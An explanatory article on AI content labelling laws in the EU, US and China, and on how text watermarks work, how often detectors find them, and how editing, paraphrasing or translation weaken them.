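# Will AI labelling and watermark laws make machine-written text identifiable?

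## What do the laws require, and what do people expect of them?

AI labelling laws aim to show people when a machine produced a piece of content. The European Union and China both have such laws in force. The United States federal government began work on its own rules in 2023 but never imposed any obligation on private companies. The rules cover images, audio and video as well as text. Text is the difficult case, because a reader can copy the words out of a file without copying anything else in it.

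The laws rely on two kinds of signal. A *marking* is a signal in or attached to AI output that software can read. A *label* is a notice that a human reader can see, such as a line above an article stating that AI wrote it. The two main markings for text are provenance metadata and watermarks. Provenance metadata is stored in the file with the text and records where the text came from, often with a cryptographic signature. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers don't notice, but that software called a detector can find with the help of a secret key.

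### The expectation

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, the administration promised guidance on "watermarking to clearly label AI-generated content", which Colman quoted at the time in *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order*. The order, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110* (2024), gives the purpose of this work: "so that Americans are able to determine when content is generated using AI" and when it is not. Determining when it is not is much harder, because readers have to infer that a person wrote a text from the absence of a mark, and that inference works only if nearly all machine-written text carries one.

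European officials have used milder words. The European Commission wrote in a press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), that the rules "will help people recognise" AI content. The EU's code of practice for AI companies, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets a similar goal in Measure 3.1, which says a company's marking and detection tools should be "capable of enabling natural persons to distinguish" content from that company's own AI system. The measure has no numerical target, and the test is whether people can access and understand the detection results. It covers only a company's own system, so a tool that meets it may not show whether another company's model wrote a text.

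The press has made bolder claims. In August 2026 Pieter Haeck of Politico reported that hiding one's use of AI was "about to get much harder", according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Ashley Casovan, an expert in Haeck's article, described a move from making an educated judgement about whether something is AI-generated to seeing a verified symbol or overlay. That description suits an image on a social network better than a paragraph in an email, which shows no symbol unless somebody adds one. The Greek business site newmoney went further in *Γράφετε χρησιμοποιώντας τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026), asking in the headline whether the reader writes with AI and adding that soon everyone will be able to know.

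By December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether texts were machine-written. The former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson told Byrne's outlet that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

### The EU's duty to mark

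The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of AI systems to mark the systems' output, and requires deployers to label it in some cases. A *provider* is a company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper or a ministry.

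Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The main official interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *EU AI Act Update*, expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the Act.

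The Commission reads feasibility as an objective standard that does not depend on a provider's wealth, but no provider has to use a technique that does not yet exist or is not yet on the market. The feasibility limit matters a lot for text, because a provider can comply by using the best available watermark for a short passage even if that watermark is unreliable. The provider must also make some means of detection available.

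The duty applies to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU. It also applies to complete AI systems released under an open-source licence. Article 50 does not cover a developer that releases only a component, such as a bare model, that is not an AI system in itself, though the Commission encourages such developers to build in marking. A person who downloads such a model and runs it at home may therefore produce text that no company had a duty to mark.

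A good deal of other text escapes the duty too. The European Commission lists, among other things:

- very short output, such as single words and image captions;
- source code, including comments that form an integral part of it;
- messages that pass only between machines;
- corrections of grammar and spelling, and minor polishing of style;
- translations.

Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning of a text. Machine translations are exempt, which is perhaps the most surprising exemption, since a machine writes every word. The Commission reasons that the AI has not substantially altered the content it received.

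Providers may mark more text than the law requires. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that the watermark in Anthropic's Claude models also flags text that Claude only proofread. So a watermark in an email doesn't necessarily mean that the AI wrote it, or that the law would treat it as AI-generated.

### The EU's duty to label

Only Article 50(4) requires a disclosure that ordinary readers of a text can see. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text, but only if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

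The Commission's guidelines define published text as text available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers. This excludes private correspondence, even when its purpose is professional, and documents on a company's internal network. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, justice, the environment, consumer safety, and developments in science or the economy that merit public debate. The rule therefore covers an AI summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision. It does not cover a fantasy novel written by an AI, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot gives to the one person who asked for it.

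Text that meets the whole condition is still exempt from labelling if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and must examine the substance, including checking the facts. A spell-check or cursory approval is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher must also make contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. For example, an AI-written newspaper article that an editor has properly checked would not need a label, but a self-published AI book on climate change would need one if nobody competent had reviewed it.

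Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, reads the provision the same way. It told its clients that laws generally do not require them to disclose every use of AI, and that the European duty to disclose AI text no longer applies after genuine and documented human review. Deployers who follow the code of practice may need less documentation than that phrase suggests. Bontcheva and colleagues ask those outside the regulated media to have a review policy and name the person responsible, but not to record each review. A reader who finds an unlabelled article on health policy cannot tell from the missing label whether a person wrote it, an editor checked a machine's draft, or the publisher broke the law.

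Under the Act, private individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label the text. The Commission's example is students who use AI to write their homework. Teachers are probably among the readers who most want to know, but they have to rely on the provider's marking, if it is there and they can check it. Websites that merely host other people's text are not deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels but cannot compel them to under the Act.

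Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that day until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. Most of the chatbots people used that summer belonged to this older group (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The extra four months never applied to deployers (Morgan Lewis, 2026), and systems that came to market on or after 2 August had to comply from the outset. Nobody has to mark text generated before 2 August retroactively, but a deployer who publishes such text after that date must label it if it falls under Article 50(4). Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms.

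### What the Code of Practice asks for text

The Act leaves the choice of technique open. The Code of Practice, which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, provides the detail. It starts from the distinction between text contained in a file and text that is not.

*Free-form text* is a bare sequence of characters, such as an answer in a chat window. It cannot carry metadata, so Bontcheva and colleagues accept a watermark alone. *Containerised text* is stored in a file format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document. It needs both a watermark in the words and digitally signed metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The distinction is not always clear, because the Code's glossary gives text inside an HTML file as an example of containerised text and text shown on a website as an example of free-form text,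 although most web pages are HTML files.

Under the Code, text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. A token is the unit in which a language model writes, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. The drafters say current techniques can watermark a text of this length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that the drafters had discussed the figure with major providers, as Uuk reports. Many product reviews, social media posts and everyday emails are shorter than 150 words, so much of the text that people would like to check needs no watermark. The drafters concede that a watermark may be less reliable in text just above the threshold than in a very long text, so they let providers restrict who can use the detector for free-form text.

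A provider may also log its output and check a suspect text against the log. Under the Code, this is optional and cannot replace marking.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code, which should bring them more legal certainty and less paperwork. Under the guidelines, authorities may also count adherence in a company's favour when they set a fine. This treatment depends on the Code passing a formal adequacy assessment, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

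Anthropic's watermark applies to Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Southern reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, that OpenAI would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface can opt in to the watermark. The European rules may therefore do little to help readers identify text that someone generated with ChatGPT outside the EU.

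### The United States

Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, is much more modest than the promise that accompanied it. It set up a sequence of government documents:

1. Within 240 days, the Secretary of Commerce was to report on existing methods for tracing where content comes from, labelling synthetic content (by watermarking, for example) and detecting it.
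2. Within 180 days of that report, the Secretary was to develop guidance on the available tools and practices.
3. Within a further 180 days, the Office of Management and Budget was to issue guidance to federal agencies on labelling and authenticating the content that they themselves produce or publish.

The order also directed the council in charge of federal purchasing rules to consider amending them in line with this guidance. The section did not require private companies to mark or label anything. The stated purpose of the last step was to strengthen public confidence in official government content, which is a different goal from telling whether a stranger's essay came from a chatbot.

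The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, contributed to the first step with *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), released as a draft in April 2024 and in final form that November. The document is an overview of technical approaches and creates no obligations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If every office had used all the time the order allowed, the labelling guidance for agencies would have been due around June 2025, five months after the revocation.

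The think tank CEPA notes that no federal requirement to watermark AI content has replaced it. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

### China

China's rules go further than the EU's in what they require companies to show readers. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other state bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that specifies the format. They require companies that offer AI services to the public to use two kinds of label.

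An *explicit label* is a notice that users can see. Under Article 4 of the measures, chatbots and AI writing services must place one at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of the text, or show a prominent notice in the interface or around the text. The standard requires wording that names AI and states that the content is generated or synthetic. If users can download or export the output, the file must also contain an explicit label. European providers have no comparable duty to put a visible notice on text their systems write.

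An *implicit label* is a marking, which Article 5 of the Chinese measures requires the provider to put in the file's metadata. The metadata must include the fact that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Text without a file, such as a passage pasted into a message, has no metadata to hold the compulsory marking, so the Chinese rules guarantee less for it than the European Code does.

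The measures also give online platforms duties that the AI Act does not. Under Article 6, a platform must check the metadata of uploaded files. If it finds an implicit label, it must display a notice that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares the content AI-generated, the notice must say that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI generation, the notice must say that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. Users who publish AI content must declare it, with no exception for private individuals like the one in the EU. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the labels.

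Under Article 9, a provider may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user becomes responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep records of the transaction for at least six months. Those records help an investigator who already suspects a text and knows which provider to ask, but they do not help a reader tell that the text is machine-written.

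The table sets the regimes side by side, with the two European duties in separate rows.

| Regime | Who must act | Which text | Form of the mark | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers | AI output, except translations, light edits, source code and very short text | Under the Code: a watermark, plus signed metadata if the text is in a file | Anyone with access to a suitable detector or metadata reader |
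| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Published text on matters of public interest, without human review and editorial responsibility | Visible label | Any reader |
| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Federal agencies | The government's own content | Left to later guidance | Left to later guidance |
| China, 2025 measures | Providers, platforms and users who publish | Output of public AI services; users can request it without the visible label | Visible label, plus file metadata | Any reader for the label; software for the metadata |

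## How does a text watermark work, and what does finding one show?

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software running the model then picks one at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 30% is chosen about three times in ten. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that needs one more adjective. "Sugary" has almost no chance of being chosen, but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and a random number determines which one appears.

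A text watermark changes where that random number comes from. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson proposed choosing each token with a cryptographic pseudorandom function, in a passage that *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes. Such a function produces numbers that look random to anyone without the key, but it always gives the same number for the same input. The method has four steps:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens of the text.
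2. From this input, the function computes a number for each candidate token.
3. The software picks the next token using both these numbers and the model's probabilities.
4. The new token joins the text, so the input changes and the next step gets fresh numbers.

To check a text, the detector repeats the first two steps at each position and tests whether the words match the key's numbers more often than they would by chance. It needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's prompt. Copying and pasting doesn't remove the pattern, because it is in the words.

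Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* compares text watermarking to a person who uses a secret number instead of a coin to generate a sequence of heads and tails. The sequence looks random, but anyone with the secret number can reproduce it. A fair coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 flips of the sequence. The match is looser in language because the model's probabilities also influence every choice, so a detector needs many more than 12 words.

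### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that is easiest to check by hand. Before each token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green part and a red part. In a simple version, each part is half the vocabulary. The software raises the probabilities of the green tokens a little and then draws a token as usual. The software can still draw a red token if it fits the sentence much better.

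The detector counts the green tokens. In unwatermarked text, each token has an even chance of being green, so 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 100, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, dividing the excess of 30 by 7.07 gives a *z*-score of 4.24. Only about 1 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts of this length would have a count that high.

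A watermark is easier to detect reliably in a longer passage. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, a 50-token passage has a *z*-score of only 2.1, which about one unwatermarked passage in 60 would reach by chance. At 400 tokens the *z*-score is 6, which about one in a billion would reach by chance. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives a made-up example of a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words have a natural substitute. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, and four match in the ordinary one. Seven or more matches would happen by chance in about one in 28 such paragraphs, which is far too often to justify an accusation.

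Detection depends more on how many real choices the model had than on how many words it wrote. Anthropic notes that only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark cannot influence that word. In a 200-token mathematical proof with 160 tokens fixed in this way, about 80 of those 160 will be green by chance. If 65% of the other 40 are green, that adds 26, for a total of 106 and a *z*-score of 0.85. Roughly one unwatermarked text in five would score at least as high. Code has the same problem, since replacing one term with another may break the program, although comments leave more freedom.

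### Methods that keep the model's probabilities

Green lists make some words more likely than they would be without the watermark. The Meta paper *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with *distortion-free* methods, which produce each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, on average over all possible keys.

Aaronson's method, now known as Gumbel-max, was the first of these for language models. The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. It raises each *R* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and an *R* of 0.5, while "grey" has 40% and 0.7. The results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey". Over many keys, it would pick "overcast" 60% of the time.

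The winning tokens tend to have high values of *R*, so the detector gives each token a score that rises with *R*. The score is −ln(1 − *R*), which averages 1 in unwatermarked text. When the model has two equally likely words to choose from, the watermark raises the average to 1.5. When one word has a probability of 99% and the other has 1%, the average is only about 1.05. Predictable text therefore carries little signal under this method too.

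With Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, and a recurring phrase can trap the model in a loop. To avoid this, later methods put some ordinary randomness back, which usually weakens the signal.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a tournament. The software draws a set of candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates and uses a key to score them in each round. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the last one left becomes the next token in the text. A random key is equally likely to favour any candidate, so on average the model's probabilities stay the same. The detector checks whether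 the tokens in a text have higher scores than would be expected by chance.

OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, limits how much the key can restrict the model's choice of words. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, explained the idea in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The odds are still even across all the keys, but any one key makes one word more likely, and the detector can pick up that difference. Because the key never decides the word outright, the model can still answer the same question in different ways.

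That freedom seems to have a drawback. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that there are texts in which a Gumbel-max watermark is detectable and a textGrain watermark is not, whatever statistical test the detector uses. This happens in highly predictable text. They trace the difference to how textGrain divides up the choices, and built a toy alternative that uses the same amount of the model's freedom but remains detectable where textGrain is not. Their theorems concern very long texts, so they don't predict a detection rate for an ordinary essay.

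### How often do current systems find their own watermark?

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's explanation of August 2026 says that confidence rises with length, but it gives no detection rates.

OpenAI has published some detection rates for its text watermark. Its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Those rates are for unedited text at a target false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI described the detection rate for mathematics only as "substantially lower". It calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

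Mistral announced its Keyrings watermark on 2 December 2026. It is a form of Gumbel-max that has many keys and secretly picks a set of them for each request, so repeated prompts get different answers. Mistral reports that its detector found 91–95% of watermarked 256-token responses at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%.

These figures can't be used to rank Keyrings above textGrain, because the text lengths, models, subject matter and false-positive targets differ. The target alone can make a large difference, as the green-list test shows. For a 200-token text, a false-positive rate of 1% means flagging anything with at least 117 green tokens, while a rate of 0.1% requires at least 123. If watermarked texts contain 125 green tokens on average, the first rule catches about 89% of them and the second about 64%, although the watermark is the same. A provider can also raise the detection rate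 by letting the key control more of the choices, but this makes the text less varied.

In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared several watermarking methods by having an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer everyday questions in 200 tokens. They adjusted the methods to give equally varied answers and set each method's false-positive rate at 0.1%. They then repeated the test with *speculative decoding*, a common way of speeding up a model in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or replaces them.

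| Method | Detection rate, ordinary generation | Detection rate, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (Google DeepMind) | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal (Meta) | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta) | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, the detection rates for SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 are too close to rank, given margins of error of two to four percentage points. The second column is more worrying because it suggests that a routine engineering decision can greatly weaken a watermark. The drop may be smaller in practice. When Meta's researchers used OpenAI's own procedure for combining textGrain with speculative decoding, detection rose to 84%, though the speed-up was slightly smaller. Detection for Gemini and Claude may also fall less than the 50% figure implies if their makers combine the techniques differently.

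The rankings call for some caution, because Meta's comparison puts Meta's newest method first, Mistral's puts Keyrings first, and OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested. Still, the results are fairly consistent for unedited prose of 200 to 400 tokens, where a good detector misses perhaps one in twenty to one in five watermarked passages.

### Does watermarking make the writing worse?

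When Anthropic announced its watermark, critics objected that any influence on a model's word choices must make the text worse. The US law firm ArentFox Schiff states the objection in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*: a model should choose the word that best fits the meaning, tone and context, and watermarking sacrifices that precision to show where the text came from.

The objection that watermarks worsen word choice has some force against green lists, which push the model towards words it would otherwise have used less. It is much weaker against distortion-free methods. A model without a watermark already draws at random from the plausible words, and these methods only change the source of the randomness, so they don't systematically favour worse words. Where a single word is clearly right, the model normally gives it nearly all of the probability, and the key can hardly change the outcome.

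The largest test of whether watermarking lowers the quality of text took place on Google's Gemini chatbot. Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. Dathathri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses. In a separate study, raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Meta ran 6,000 such comparisons in five languages for TextSeal, with the same result. 樊 reports that OpenAI found no meaningful loss when it ran its Astra model on standard benchmarks with textGrain switched on.

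All of these tests come from companies that wanted their watermark to work, and thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of writing quality. A lawyer or a poet might care about differences that a Gemini user would never notice. But the theory and the tests agree, and the critics Uuk describes argued from principle, without measurements of their own.

Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, another co-chair of the Code of Practice, also rejected the criticism. According to Uuk, Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in texts below the Code's 200-token threshold, and Pedreschi agreed. Short texts probably suffer because they offer few word choices, so a detectable watermark would have to steer the model away from its most probable words more often.

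Engineers who design watermarks worry that they could reduce variety. Because a provider uses a limited number of keys, answers to the same prompt can become more alike, even when each one reads well. Nobody would notice this from a single essay, but someone who asks a chatbot for 20 different slogans might.

### What does a result mean?

A positive result means that the words match one provider's key too well for chance to be a good explanation, so that provider's model was probably involved. How probable this is depends on both the detector and how common watermarked text is among the texts being checked.

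Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of about 200 tokens with a detector that finds 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 100 of the essays carry the watermark, the detector flags 80 of them and about 9 others, so about nine in ten flags are correct. If only 10 essays carry it, the detector flags 8 of them and about 10 others, so more than half of the flagged essays carry no watermark. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer essays but misses more of the watermarked ones.

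Even a correct positive result does not show what the model did. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". The watermark also does not identify who used the model or measure how much of the text a person wrote. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original and the AI Act did not require a mark.

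Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude just to clean up, translate or format a press release could leave an AI signature in it. The warning is right for translation, but the risk from light proofreading is smaller than it sounds. Nearly all the words remain the writer's own, and Anthropic says the few corrections may not be enough for the detector to register. The signal grows with the amount of rewriting, so the difficult cases are texts edited more than lightly but not fully redrafted.

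Earp et al. (2026) argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* that, in academic publishing, even perfect detection would be a poor guide to a person's intellectual contribution. It would flag an article that Claude translated for a scientist who had spent two years on the experiment, but not one that a colleague wrote by hand using an idea from Claude. This is a serious objection for a journal that wants to know who did the thinking, but it matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether a machine chose the words.

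A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons Claude's own output may lack a detectable mark. The passage may be too short, Claude may have written it before Anthropic added watermarking to that model, or someone may have edited it heavily. With some older Claude models, the watermark is also unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. A detector for Claude's watermark cannot recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini, because each company has its own key. Checking with every provider would still miss text from any model that has no watermark.

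Programs such as Pangram and GPTZero need no key, because they assess a text's style and look for phrases that AI models overuse. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram almost never mislabelled human text as AI or AI text as human in their sample. It remained largely accurate even on passages of fewer than 50 words, which are too short to carry much of a watermark.

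## Does the watermark survive editing, and can it be forged?

A text watermark survives copying and pasting, but it quickly gets harder to detect as people change the words. OpenAI tested its textGrain watermark on 400-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in 92% of the unedited passages. That rate fell to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words and to 17% when they replaced 25%, 樊 reports. A passage of that length has about 300 words, so the larger edit changed roughly 75 of them. Luis A. (2026) points out in *Tus textos de ChatGPT tendrán una huella invisible que podrán delatarte* that these figures come from one evaluation and may not hold for every document.

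Paraphrasing and translation change far more than a quarter of the words. Rijo writes that OpenAI's pattern mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. A translation keeps almost none of the original tokens apart from names and numbers, so the detector has little left to test. But if another watermarked model translates the text, the result may carry that model's watermark instead.

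### Why a few changes do so much damage

Most current methods tie the signal in each token to the tokens just before it. According to 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), textGrain does this too, using a window of preceding text. Changing a word therefore makes the detector get the wrong result at that position and every later position whose window includes the changed word.

Suppose the window is *h* tokens long and an editor replaces a fraction *r* of the tokens at random. A position keeps its signal only if its own token and all *h* tokens before it are unchanged. The share of positions that survive is therefore about

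(1 − *r*)^(*h* + 1)

With a window of four tokens, 59% of the signal survives when an editor replaces 10% of the tokens, and 24% survives when 25% are replaced. In a 400-token passage, that leaves about 236 and 95 positions that still carry the watermark. The other positions match the key only by chance, which dilutes the signal.

The four-token window is an illustration, not textGrain's design, and would predict a steeper fall in detection than OpenAI measured. If the detector's score behaves like the *z*-score in the green-list test, the detection rate would drop from 92% to about 45% and then to 7%. A shorter window would fit OpenAI's results better. So would edits that are close together, because they spoil many of the same positions.

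A better detector might recover some of the loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied texts in which only some positions still carry textGrain's signal. They proved that OpenAI's published detection method, which adds up a score for each token, misses a share of watermarks that shrinks more slowly as edited texts get longer than it would with the best possible test. Their own detector reaches the optimal rate in theory.

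Their results also show why watermarks are much easier to detect in longer texts. In prose that regularly offers a real choice of words, a watermark stays detectable in the long run if the number of tokens that still carry it grows faster than the square root of the text's length. For a text of 400 tokens, the square root is 20, or 5% of the tokens. For 40,000 tokens, it is 200, or 0.5%. A book can therefore stay identifiable after losing most of its watermark, a loss that would make a short essay unidentifiable.

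### What a detector misses after editing

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 texts of 400 tokens each. A watermarked model wrote 300 of them and people wrote the other 700. The table applies OpenAI's detection rates and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Words replaced in the machine-written texts | Watermarked texts found | Watermarked texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine-written share of the unflagged texts |
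|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 276 | 24 | 7 | 3% |
| 10% | 198 | 102 | 7 | 13% |
| 25% | 51 | 249 | 7 | 26% |

A flag remains fairly good evidence even in the last row, where 51 of the 58 flagged texts are machine-written. But after heavy editing, the editor learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag. Before running the detector, the editor knew that 30% of the texts came from the model, and 26% of the unflagged texts still do.

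### From paraphrasing to an impossibility proof

In 2023, soon after the first watermarks appeared, Krishna and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs, and its rewrites evaded a watermark detector and several detectors that rely on style. They suggested that providers instead store everything their models write and search it for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. In their tests, this method found 80–97% of the paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. The drawback is that providers have to keep a searchable record of what users received.

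Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied the same year that paraphrasing usually weakens a watermark without erasing it, because a rewrite tends to keep some of the original phrases. After people had paraphrased texts heavily, the detector needed about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) on average to find the watermark, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In tests with language models as the paraphrasers, a randomly chosen paraphrased watermarked text of 200 tokens got a higher detector score than a randomly chosen ordinary text more than 85% of the time.

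If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked texts follow bell curves of the same width, a detector that ranks 85% of pairs correctly finds only about 20% of the watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. So the reply works well for a long report or a thesis chapter, but much less well for a one-page essay.

Later in 2023, *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) raised a more fundamental objection. It defined a watermark as *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the text significantly worse, and proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. The proof mainly assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still a good answer, and can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good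 answers to the prompt. Most of those cannot carry the watermark, because a detector that recognised most good answers would also flag a great deal of human writing.

Zhang and colleagues also removed three existing text watermarks in practice, with only a minor loss of quality. They expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested those assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) and found them less reliable than the proof suggests. Every text they examined still held traces of its origin after hundreds of edits, and automatic quality judges were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% counting only results whose quality human reviewers accepted.

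The theorem still holds because it concerns whether an attacker could remove a watermark, however much effort that takes. It rules out a perfect watermark, but not one that is very hard to remove. The proof also matters somewhat less for the watermarks companies use today, since ordinary paraphrasing already removes much of their signal.

### Have newer watermarks solved the problem?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that paraphrasing defeats watermarks based on individual word choices. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) reports that detection of SynthID-Text dropped sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation. *VOW* (2026) proposes its own watermark and compares it with others. None remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing, and VOW's detection rate stayed below 10% in both paraphrasing tests. Replacing words with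 synonyms reduced detection much less.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), which examines whether a court could rely on a watermark, reports the most dramatic figures. Paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text's watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had first found it, and removed the watermarks of two green-list methods every time. But the test used a research toolkit's version of SynthID-Text, which detected only 20% of watermarked texts before paraphrasing. The detection rate in Meta's comparison was 89%, so the 58 out of 59 probably overstates how fragile a well-tuned version is. The paper also cites other researchers' detection rates for SynthID-Text of 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation, which are still too low for a failure to find the watermark to show that someone didn't use AI.

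Some recent results look much better. *ByteMark* (2026) reports tests of five watermarks on texts that had 15% of their words deleted, or random tokens inserted amounting to 15% of their length. For four of the five, including SynthID-Text, the detector still scored a watermarked text above a human one in more than 95% of random pairs. *ByteMark* warns that a detector can do well on this measure and still miss many watermarked texts at a fixed threshold. With the same bell curves as before, a detector that ranks 95% of pairs correctly finds only half of the watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a watermark survives editing, depending on which measure they use.

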